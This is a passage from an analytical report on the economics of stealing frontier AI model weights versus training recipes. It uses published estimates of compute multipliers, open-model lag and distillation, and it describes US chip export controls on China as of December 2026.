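The best public attempt to separate one developer's methods from everybody's comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted this equation, in which y is the share of questions a model gets right after a correction for guessing:

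ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute would predict. The remainder is specific to each model. The coefficient b came out at 0.79. The researchers convert any of the other effects into a compute multiplier by asking how much extra compute would raise the score by the same amount:

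M = 10^(effect ÷ b)

The effect for the third and last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives 7.5, so matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times the compute. Over roughly a year and a half, this gain is broadly in line with the older trend. But nearly all of it came between the first period and the second, and the third period's effect is slightly smaller than the second's, so the data give little support to a steady rate. A rival that follows the published research already has this shared 7.5-fold gain.

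The developer effects are closer to what a thief would want to know. Relative to small developers, the paper reports multipliers of 2.3 for DeepSeek, 60.5 for Microsoft and about 61 at the top of the range. Converting the other coefficients the same way gives the rest of this table.

| Developer | Multiplier over small developers | Clearly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |
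| Meta | 4.8 | Weakly |
| Google | 6.2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | No |
| OpenAI | 10.5 | No |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |

The table's higher multipliers for Nvidia and Microsoft are not good evidence that their recipes are worth more to a thief than OpenAI's. The sample contains few models from the closed labs, and their estimates are very loose, with a rough 95% range for OpenAI's multiplier of 0.2 to about 550. The high figures belong to companies that have put a lot of work into small, efficient models. Microsoft's Phi series, which Ho mentions as a good example of what synthetic data can do, learned largely from text that other models had generated. The "developer effect" in the regression therefore includes the benefit of a good teacher model, as well as good datasets and fine-tuning. A thief who took only the training code would get only some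 of that effect.

The effect also includes any skill at preparing models for this kind of test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a test of hard maths problems, the spread between a company's more and less efficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted maths.

That 41-fold spread is the gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles after allowing for developer, period and compute. Some of it must be error in the compute figures, and some reflects fine-tuning, since many of the 809 models are variants of the same base model. But the spread still suggests that knowing a company's general methods is worth much less than knowing exactly how it made its best model.

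For a theft, the ratio between victim and thief matters more than either one's lead over small developers. If DeepSeek had stolen OpenAI's recipe, the point estimates imply a gain of about 4.6 (10.5 ÷ 2.3), though the uncertainty is so large that this is little better than a guess. Sanderson and colleagues offer another comparison, between Meta and DeepSeek. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, took 30.84 million GPU hours to train and scored no better than DeepSeek-V3, which took an eleventh as many GPU hours on slightly worse chips. They acknowledge that the comparison mixes several methods, and it doesn't allow for anything DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models.

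### Why compute explains most of the frontier

Mertens and colleagues' best-known finding is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They compared the best model at the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose by 2.5 in the regression's units. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies' methods 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, meaning GPT-4.5 used its compute less effectively than expected for an OpenAI model of its time.

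The paper's compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 operations, looks wrong. It is about 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B, and at 30% of peak it would keep 1.7 million H100s busy for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about that many in total at the end of 2025, ten months after it released the model. The researchers relied on outside estimates for large closed models and say that these are very uncertain. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute would have contributed about 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the negative remainder would shrink by the same amount. Compute would still be the main cause, as the researchers also found when they left out the doubtful models.

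The 80–90% figure explains why a model beats an older one trained with thousands of times less compute. Any plausible recipe looks small beside a gap that large, so the figure doesn't mean that a stolen recipe is worth only the other 10–20%. When two labs have the same compute, any difference between their models comes from recipe, data and luck. The figure is relevant to a thief with far less compute than its victim, because no multiplier in the table is large enough to make up the shortage.

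The data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because the researchers had no figures for the compute those models use for reasoning. Adding ten reasoning models left the main decomposition unchanged but made frontier progress appear somewhat less dependent on compute. The use of reinforcement learning has grown a lot since then, so frontier progress may now depend even less on compute.

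### Gains that grow with the run

Gundlach and colleagues asked whether the multiplier depends on scale. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and measured how much compute each needed to reach a given loss (the error in predicting the next token). The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy threshold, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one, which took bigger runs.

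The mathematics is simple. In both kinds of network the loss, above a floor that no model can get below, falls as a power of compute. If it falls as C^−α for the old recipe and as C^−β for the new one, then

f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β)

where k is a constant. When the two exponents are equal, f is the same at every scale. When β is larger, f keeps growing for as long as the pattern holds. The Transformer had the larger exponent. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a large run in 2023, gave an advantage of 352 even for a Transformer that divided its compute between model size and data in a way researchers later found wasteful.

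The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, five orders of magnitude below the target, so the estimate relies on a long extrapolation. Ho describes the extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper as heroic. Gundlach and colleagues report that small errors in the LSTM's exponent would change the multiplier substantially. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap.

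The researchers' findings about later methods matter more to a thief. They took a modern Transformer and undid four improvements made after 2017, in its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The older version was less efficient, but its scaling exponent was almost the same. Most of the methods they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the factor was about the same for the smallest models as for the biggest. If a lab's unpublished methods resemble these, they would save a thief with little compute about the same proportion as a thief with a lot.

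Their other scale-dependent gain is an insight that can be stated in one sentence. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a growing compute budget between a bigger model and more data, but it gave too little to data. Two years later, a team at Google DeepMind showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. This correction saves next to nothing at the small scales where OpenAI had tested its rule, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cuts the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7. Someone who learned it early could have done a frontier training run with almost three-quarters less compute, while a group training small models would have gained little.

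Sanderson and colleagues sort methods into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of compute. They put the Transformer and mixture-of-experts in the second group, and expect the biggest gains from mixture-of-experts above about 10²³ operations. They then tested several methods on two GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. In the smaller model, multi-query attention and sparse attention (in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones) made training less efficient, with multipliers of 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger model, the multipliers rose to 0.93 and 0.96.

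Three of the methods that should have worked equally well at any scale gave a combined multiplier of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one. This suggests that multipliers change with scale, but two model sizes, one about twice the other, are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The published numbers are also hard to reconcile, because the larger model has a multiplier below 1 with sparse attention even though it reached a clearly lower loss than the unmodified model.

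Neither group tested RL at scale. Ho cites a 2025 study in which better RL algorithms changed the slope of the training curve, which would make their gains grow with compute. If that holds generally, a stolen RL recipe would be worth more to a rival with large runs than to one with a few hundred chips, though the smaller rival could also use it.

A thief with small runs should therefore expect something between the two columns of the earlier table. The recipe's ordinary refinements probably transfer, at least if the thief retunes the settings for its own model size. The changes a lab developed because its runs had become so large may give no benefit or do harm. The two kinds are hard to tell apart without large runs, and Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. For a compute-rich thief, much of the recipe's value may be in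 learning which ideas work at large scale.

A small rival might do better to steal the victim's methods for making small models, where Mertens and colleagues found the largest efficiency differences. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the study period, with company methods and shared progress contributing about equally. Many of these methods rely on a larger teacher model, but an open-weight model can serve as the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example described by Ho, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. The student doesn't become better than its teacher this way, so the thief would save compute but wouldn't get a more capable model.

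### A recipe without its data

A recipe covers how to prepare training data but doesn't include the data itself, which matters a good deal if most of the gain comes from the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the different combinations, and measured them on a set of fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12.0 times more compute, and switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times more.

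On these figures, a thief who took the 2025 model recipe but kept using the 2019 data would have missed most of the available gain. Beren Millidge had argued similarly in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He allowed for partial exceptions in RL and recent architectures, but thought much of RL's success also depended on data, because models had to be good enough to earn some reward before RL training could work.

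Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better data had contributed at most about a factor of 3, which is lower than Patel and Han's figure. They based this estimate on other people's experiments, not their own, and call it highly uncertain. The figures differ partly because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, which makes it hard to compare models trained on different text. Patel and Han tested what the models could do, and better data should show up more clearly in such tests.

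Patel and Han are cautious about their result because their models were tiny, and small models benefit most from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to waste. A large model can absorb a great deal of mediocre text, and strict filtering might leave too little to train it on. They also think that better model recipes mainly helped by making huge runs possible at all, keeping training stable and fitting it into memory. A small-scale measurement of efficiency doesn't capture that benefit, which would be worth a lot to a rival about to start its first very large run and almost nothing to one that will never attempt it.

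How much the thief loses by leaving the data behind depends on the kind of data. Most of the datasets in the experiment are different selections from the same public web crawl. Anyone with the filtering method and enough ordinary computers could repeat the selection, so stealing the method would bring most of the gain. But a thief can't use a description to rebuild text that a lab has licensed, answers it has paid experts to write, or the tasks it uses for RL. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL tasks, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Where the victim relies heavily on such data, an analyst should lower the multiplier for a theft that took only code and documents.

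### Adding up several stolen methods

A thief rarely takes a complete recipe, so an analyst more often has a list of methods the thief may have learned, each with its own published multiplier. Multiplying these together overstates the total savings, because methods often fix the same inefficiency. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the changes that separate their LSTM from a modern Transformer and got 21.7, but they measured a total gain of only 7.9 when they trained the modern model.

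Patel and Han's results contain a similar gap, even though they describe the gains from data and from model recipes as mostly independent. The two gains multiply to about 44-fold, but when both were changed at once, the measured gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gains can evidently be independent in test scores without their compute savings multiplying.

In both cases the true total was close to the product raised to the power 0.7. With this correction, three methods that each save a factor of 2 would together save a factor of about 4.3 instead of 8. Sanderson and colleagues' three methods overlapped less. Their combined gain was only 5% below the product in the smaller model and 6% below in the larger, so the correction can be too severe for a short list of unrelated methods. The analyst should also exclude any methods the thief already used, which for a competent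 developer may be most of the list.

For a rival that already trains good models, a pretraining multiplier between 2 and 10 seems reasonable, with 4 as a middle value. Comparisons of OpenAI with DeepSeek and of DeepSeek with Meta both give values in or near this range, although neither is strong evidence. For a rival with small runs, a safer estimate is 1 to 4. A developer that is far behind could gain more than 10, but much of that gain is available from published research at no risk. Post-training needs a separate estimate. The tenfold gain from the first reasoning models is probably close to the most a single stolen post-training idea could provide. Methods that depend on a particular kind of chip may be worth less to a rival that uses another.

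The advantage is temporary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an insight's shelf life by how soon better methods replace it and how soon others discover it independently, and they expect this to vary from weeks to years. The field's yearly trend gives a rough idea of how fast a rival would have caught up anyway. If public research would have improved the thief's own methods threefold a year, a fourfold advantage is worth about 15 months. At tenfold a year, it is worth about seven months. A thief that keeps developing what it stole could stay ahead for longer, until its competitors find equivalent methods.

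## Comparing weights and recipes for rivals with different amounts of compute

An analyst needs a common unit to compare the margin from stolen weights with the multiplier from a stolen recipe. Effective compute can serve, since either theft leaves the rival with a model of some quality. The comparison below is this report's own, built from the formula E = m × C. No published source sets it out, and nobody has tested it against a real theft. Its numbers are invented to show which inputs matter and aren't forecasts.

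### The run the rival can afford

Call the developer the leader (L) and the thief the rival (R). If the leader trained its best model with C_L operations and a recipe whose multiplier is m_L, whoever steals the weights gets a model with effective compute

E(weights) = m_L × C_L

A rival that steals the recipe must train the model itself, and the largest run it can afford is C_R. It gets

E(recipe) = m_L × C_R

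Dividing the first by the second leaves

E(weights) ÷ E(recipe) = C_L ÷ C_R

At the moment of the theft, the advantage of the weights over the recipe therefore equals the ratio of the leader's training compute to the rival's. The recipe gives a rival the better model only if the rival can train with more compute than the leader used.

Suppose the leader's run uses C_L = 100 units of compute and its multiplier is m_L = 4, while every rival starts with m_R = 1. If one unit is 10²⁴ operations, the leader's run uses 10²⁶ operations, as in the earlier example.

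| Rival's largest run | H100s needed for 90 days | With its own recipe | With the stolen recipe | With the stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 1 | 4 | 400 |
| 20 | 8,700 | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| 100 | 43,000 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 | 87,000 | 200 | 800 | 400 |

The rival with a training run of 20 gains fourfold from the recipe and twentyfold from the weights. The rival that matches the leader's compute gets the same quality from either, but with the weights it needs no training run, which leaves 43,000 chips free for three months.

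Most real rivals of the leading labs fall in the upper half of the table. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that of OpenAI's o1 at a speculative 4 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek's run would then be about a tenth the size of OpenAI's, or about 10 in the table. The essay also reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. The gap between single runs is probably narrower than this gap in total spending, since small companies seem to put a larger share of their compute into the final run.

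The ratio no longer depends on the multiplier m_L, because the recipe's efficiency is already built into the weights. Analysts should therefore agree about which theft gives the better model today, whether they think the leader's recipe is worth a factor of 2 or 60.

This conflicts with a well-known argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The essay claims that stolen algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a cluster ten or more times larger, and that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe. He may be right about the factor of ten, but it measures how much the recipe would improve on China's own methods. The weights would already reflect the same improvement, plus the leader's compute.

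He ranks the two differently because he is looking several years ahead. He thinks China may be able to outbuild the United States in data centres, which would put C_R above C_L, and in that case the formula gives the same ranking as his. He makes one exception, for the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, because he fears that a country with such a model could catch up even from far behind.

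### Free models as a floor

None of the four rivals has to fall back on its own recipe, because each can download an open-weight model. To place that model in the table, the analyst needs its lag and the speed at which the field moves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give threefold yearly growth for algorithmic efficiency and fivefold for training compute, which together make effective compute grow about 15-fold a year. With open models four months behind, the best free one stands at

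E_open = 400 ÷ 15^(4/12) = 400 ÷ 2.47 ≈ 162

The gain from a theft is the improvement over whichever is better, this free model or the rival's own.

| Rival's largest run | Best model without theft | Gain from the recipe | Gain from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 (free) | none | 2.5-fold |
| 20 | 162 (free) | none | 2.5-fold |
| 100 | 162 (free) | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 200 | 200 (its own) | 4-fold | 2-fold |

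The two smaller rivals now gain nothing from the pretraining recipe, compared with a fourfold gain in the first table. The recipe helps a rival only if 4 × C_R exceeds 162, which requires a run of about 40, or about 17,500 H100s for 90 days. For the smallest rival, the gain from the weights falls from 400-fold to 2.5-fold.

Even a run of 40 is too small once the analyst allows for the time that training takes. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly knew how to copy a rival's methods would still need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leaders keep moving. Over those three months the free model would advance from 162 to about 320. The general condition is that the rival's run must exceed

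C_min = C_L ÷ G^((lag − training time) ÷ 12)

where G is the field's yearly growth in effective compute and both times are in months. A lag of four months and a training time of three give a minimum run of 80. If training takes as long as the lag, only a rival with a larger run than the leader's gets anything from a pretraining recipe. For hacking, where open models trail by more like seven months, the minimum falls back to about 40.

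The rival with 100 units of compute would end up with a model ahead of the free one by a factor of 1.25, which is hardly enough to justify an espionage operation. The rival with 200 units would be ahead by a factor of 2.5.

### When the recipe overtakes the weights

A rival that has the recipe and whose largest run grows g-fold a year matches the stolen model after

years = ln(C_L ÷ C_R) ÷ ln g

For the rival with a run of 20, this gives one year if its runs grow fivefold a year, as frontier runs do, and 2.3 years if they double each year. The rival with a run of 1 needs 2.9 years at the faster rate and 6.6 years at the slower one. The length of a training run should be added to each of these times.

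After one year, the rival of 20 can train a model of 400, but by then the free model stands at about 2,400, so nobody would want to use a model of 400. The overtaking time matters mainly where free models don't match the stolen model, as might happen with an unreleased model that has an unusual ability. A rival that expects to wait two or three years for its own equivalent has a strong reason to take those weights.

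For released models, it is more useful to compare how long each theft keeps the rival ahead of the free alternative. Stolen weights do so for at most four months, and the lead shrinks throughout. A stolen recipe can do so for longer, depending on how the rival uses it. If the rival's runs grow fivefold a year and it improves the stolen methods threefold a year, it keeps pace with the field and maintains its lead. If it keeps using the recipe unchanged, its lead shrinks by a factor of three a year. The rival of 200, which starts 2.5 times ahead when its first new model is ready, would then stay ahead for about ten months.

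A stolen recipe loses value almost as fast as stolen weights if the thief's training runs don't grow. The rival of 200 would lose its lead in four months if its runs stayed the same size and its methods didn't improve. Thieves therefore need to keep buying chips and doing research to get what RAND calls the generative advantage of an insight.

### Whether recipe and compute are really complements

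In absolute terms, the stolen recipe adds 3 units of effective compute to the rival with a run of 1 and 600 to the one with a run of 200. But an absolute gain in effective compute may be the wrong thing to measure, because the quality of a model rises with the logarithm of its compute, and

log E = log m + log C

Measured in log-odds, the recipe adds the same amount whatever the rival's compute. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer, so a recipe equivalent to a fourfold increase adds about 0.48. That raises a score of 50% to about 62% and a score of 20% to about 29%. Epoch AI similarly notes that when everyone learns a trick and both sides benefit equally, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold.

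The formula multiplies recipe and compute, which makes them complements in operations but not in model quality. So the formula alone doesn't show that a recipe is worth more to rivals with more compute, and the reason for thinking so has to come from other facts.

Because a free model is available, a stolen recipe gives no gain to a rival with too little compute for the minimum run, even if it would otherwise give every rival an equal step. Thresholds have a similar effect. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models performance as a function of compute budget that improves over time. The improvement lowers the compute needed for a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget can reach (the performance effect). The paper compares when actors with large, moderate and small budgets can train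 a model with a useful "Capability X". The large investor gets there first and the others follow one after another. By the time an individual can train such a model, the large investor has a better one.

Suppose that in the four-rival example the useful ability appears at an effective compute of 300. No rival has it without theft. With the recipe, the rivals with 100 and 200 units of compute reach it and the other two don't, although the recipe multiplies everyone's effective compute by four. With the weights, all four have it on the first day.

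Pilz and colleagues first assume that all actors share in efficiency improvements and that each can use only the models it trains itself, then relax both assumptions. Frontier developers have become reluctant to publish their methods, so improvements now spread mostly when employees change jobs, and espionage could give someone a model they couldn't have trained. In this framework, stealing the recipe restores the equal access to methods that secrecy took away, but the thief can still train only what its own compute allows. Stealing the weights gives the thief one model regardless of its training compute.

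Their paper also describes how the advantage of having more compute can fade. Some tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, have a performance ceiling. Programs passed 99% accuracy on that task in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. If a task reaches its ceiling at an effective compute of 80, the rival with a run of 20 could do it as well as anyone once it had the recipe. The free model at 162 could do it too, though, so a ceiling helps a recipe thief only where nobody has published a suitable model.

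If a recipe's gains grow with the size of the run, recipes and compute would be complements even on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress could amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would have made under Moore's law. At the scale of a large run in 2023, they extrapolate a 3,360-fold gain. They conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from new algorithms than those with small ones. If the leader's multiplier grows with the fourth root of effective compute, as in the earlier illustration, the stolen recipe gives a rival with 20 units of compute 47 units of effective compute instead of 80, and a rival with 200 units about 1,000 instead of 800.

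The data on actual companies don't show this pattern. Mertens and colleagues compared developers' multipliers with the size of their models and found that developers of larger models had lower multipliers, though the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The multipliers reflect more than methods, so this is weak evidence against scale-dependent gains, but it is a reason not to assume them.

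Compute also limits what a thief can do with a recipe after the first training run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that researchers need compute to develop and validate new methods, so restricting it may slow algorithmic progress. A thief still has to adapt the methods to its own chips and check that they work. To improve them threefold a year, it needs an experimental programme like the leader's. This looks like the strongest reason to expect recipes to favour rivals with more compute, because it affects whether the advantage lasts.

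### Cases where the ranking changes

#### Models that need little compute

The ratio C_L ÷ C_R is specific to the training run that produced the model, and some valuable models come from small runs. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of what OpenAI's GPT-3 took. The state with 430 H100s could do ten thousand such runs in 90 days. For a model like this, the state is a compute-rich rival, and the recipe is worth at least as much to it as the weights.

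The attempt to reproduce AlphaFold 2 supports this. Epoch AI describes how a team of academics came close within seven months, knowing some features of its design but not its training methods. Their program, RoseTTAFold, trained on 64 graphics chips for four weeks and scored 80.3% on a standard test, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. The team mostly lacked knowledge, so someone with the full recipe could presumably have closed most of the remaining gap on the same hardware.

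#### Post-training methods used on free models

The smallest rival can still use a post-training recipe on a free model. How much it gains depends on how much of the leader's advantage comes from post-training. If the leader is 2.47 times ahead of the free model, and pretraining and post-training each contribute a factor of 1.57, adding the leader's post-training raises the free model from 162 to about 255.

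The stolen weights are still better at 400, but the rival can repeat the procedure on each new free model. If free models improve 15-fold a year, the rival's improved versions pass the stolen weights after about two months. Free models improve in jumps, so the actual wait could be shorter or much longer.

Afterwards the rival stays 1.57 times ahead of what everyone else can download until open-weight developers work out the same methods, which may not take long. Epoch AI notes that several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the idea in about two weeks. A rival with several hundred chips may still gain more from stealing this kind of recipe than from stealing weights, unless it needs the strongest possible model immediately.

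#### Selling to a richer buyer

A small thief may also be acting for a buyer, in which case the table should use the buyer's compute. A buyer with a run of 20 would pay for the weights and nothing for a pretraining recipe. A buyer with a run of 200 gains twice as much from the recipe as from the weights, so it should offer more for the recipe. However, anyone can test weights by running the model, while testing a pretraining recipe takes a large training run, because a recipe that looks good in a small trial may fail at scale. A cautious buyer would therefore offer less for the recipe than the formula gives.

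Stolen weights quickly lose their resale value if they spread. Banerjee mentions that activists who believe in open source might publish a stolen model, though he thinks states would avoid this for diplomatic reasons. If someone published one, the free model would rise from 162 to 400, and other thieves' copies would no longer give them an advantage. A recipe would then help only a rival whose training run was larger than the leader's.

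Resale matters for how a developer divides its defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let a developer protect weights and algorithmic insights at different levels, for example high for weights and basic for insights. The four-rival table supports the example split for a lab that worries mostly about small attackers, but the split is risky if a small attacker can sell the insights to a customer with much more compute.

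#### Stealing both

Stolen weights and a stolen recipe are useful at different times, so a thief can benefit from both. The rival with a run of 20 can use the leader's model from the first day, then apply the leader's methods to its own runs as it gets more chips. Since it already has a model to use, it can save its compute for one large run instead of rushing out a model of its own.

A rival can also use the stolen model's output to train its next model, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold over a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 4 billion tokens of text. Even if a stolen model generated text at a tenth of the 820 tokens a second per chip estimated earlier, 25 H100s could produce that much in about three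 weeks.

A smaller model that is almost as good would let a rival with few chips run more copies, but quality falls as the model shrinks. On AIME, a maths competition test, R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A thief with the weights could distill smaller models without the recipe, but the recipe would help with the reinforcement learning that, according to Epoch AI, distillation probably can't replace.

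### How far the inputs can move

Most of the inputs are uncertain, but few of them change which theft is worth more. The table below varies them one at a time and shows how large a training run a rival needs before a pretraining recipe beats the free model. Only the row for training time includes the delay.

| Assumption | Free model (stolen weights = 400) | Smallest useful run |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: lag of 4 months, growth of 15-fold a year | 162 | 41 |
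| Lag of 3 months | 203 | 51 |
| Lag of 7 months | 82 | 21 |
| Lag of 9 months | 52 | 13 |
| Growth of 8.6-fold a year | 195 | 49 |
| Growth of 12.5-fold a year | 172 | 43 |
| Growth of 50-fold a year | 109 | 27 |
| Multiplier that grows with the run | 162 | 51 |
| Three months of training | 319 | 80 |

The growth rates come from different estimates of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four of them into 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that gives 12.5-fold. The pooled estimate is meant mainly to measure the efficiency of running models, though three of its four sources concern training. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate algorithmic gains of 2.1-fold a year and quote 4.1-fold growth in the compute of notable models, which together give 8.6-fold. The fastest case uses Ho's best guess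 of tenfold. Across this range, the smallest useful run varies only from 27 to 49.

The lag has a larger effect. If open models are nine months behind, the rival with 20 units of compute benefits somewhat from a pretraining recipe, provided it can finish training soon enough, because it reaches 80 with the recipe, compared with 52 for the free model. It would still do five times better with the weights.

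The multiplier hardly matters to these results. If the leader's recipe were worth 10 instead of 4, the stolen weights would be worth 1,000 and the free model about 405, but the smallest useful run would still be 41. The multiplier is important for a rival whose own models already beat the free one. For the rival with 200 units of compute, a recipe with a multiplier of 4 quadruples its effective compute. With a multiplier of 1.5, the recipe raises its effective compute by only half, and the stolen weights are worse than the rival's own models.

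A change in the ratio between the two runs can reverse whether the weights or the recipe is worth more, and things other than the rival's compute can change that ratio. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-4 while developers spend 100 times more compute on running the model for each task. Stolen weights would then be worth only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which the paper says has been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $78 million training cost would fall to about $5 million in two years.

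In the formula, C_L stops growing while C_R continues to rise. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 was the first model whose training passed 10²⁵ operations, which would now take about 4,300 H100s for 90 days. If leaders never went far beyond that, the rival with a run of 20 (2 × 10²⁵ operations) would use more compute than they do, and the recipe would become more valuable to steal than the weights. This hasn't happened, because final runs grew well beyond GPT-4's. But GPT-5's smaller final run suggests that run size can fall from one generation to the next.

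Heavy compute use at run time would also limit what a thief could do with the weights. A rival whose 1,000 chips could run about 590 copies of a model could run only about six if each task took 100 times more compute. Such a rival might gain more from methods that reduce the compute needed to run models, which would work on free models as well as stolen ones.

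## How chip export controls change what a state rival would want to steal

In most of the comparisons so far, the answer depended on the largest training run the rival could carry out. For a few states, the size of that run depends on American law as well as money. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Beijing also limits purchases of American chips because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese ones. Together, these policies limit the size of the training run a Chinese thief could carry out and the number of copies of a stolen model it could operate.

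### The rules in December 2026

American companies may not sell Nvidia's H100 or its newer, faster Blackwell chips to China. American officials consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H20 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026). Nvidia designed the slower H20 to fall under an earlier export limit. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory.

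Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions of the January 2026 H200 policy. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive, an outside laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and buyers must screen their own customers. Chips that enter the United States on the way to China also face a 25% tariff.

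Few H200s have reached the Chinese mainland. In April, according to Lohn, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had not yet bought any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, described "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

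By the autumn, several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October, and Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If the quarter's sales had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price, so the count may be too high or may include chips that Nvidia sold earlier or through others. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China but gave no reason.

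Renting chips was the other legal route. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used to advise that selling computing time was not an export. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already rent out more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless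 the buyer is American.

The rule exempts computing that a company uses only to recommend content, and ChinaTalk notes that for now it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. The rule could also be challenged in court, because BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. Some Nvidia distributors go further than the rule requires and won't sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

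The same rule abolished the export control on model weights. This makes no difference to a thief, because the control concerned lawful transfers and BIS had already said it would not enforce the 2025 regulation that created it.

### How much computing power China has

The most detailed public estimate of China's computing power comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the IFP's 2026 estimate as the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Before the November rule, the IFP expected 8.8 million in 2027. Rented chips made up about 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 forecast. If the rule stopped all renting and nothing replaced it, China would still have about 6 million in 2027, a third more than in 2026.

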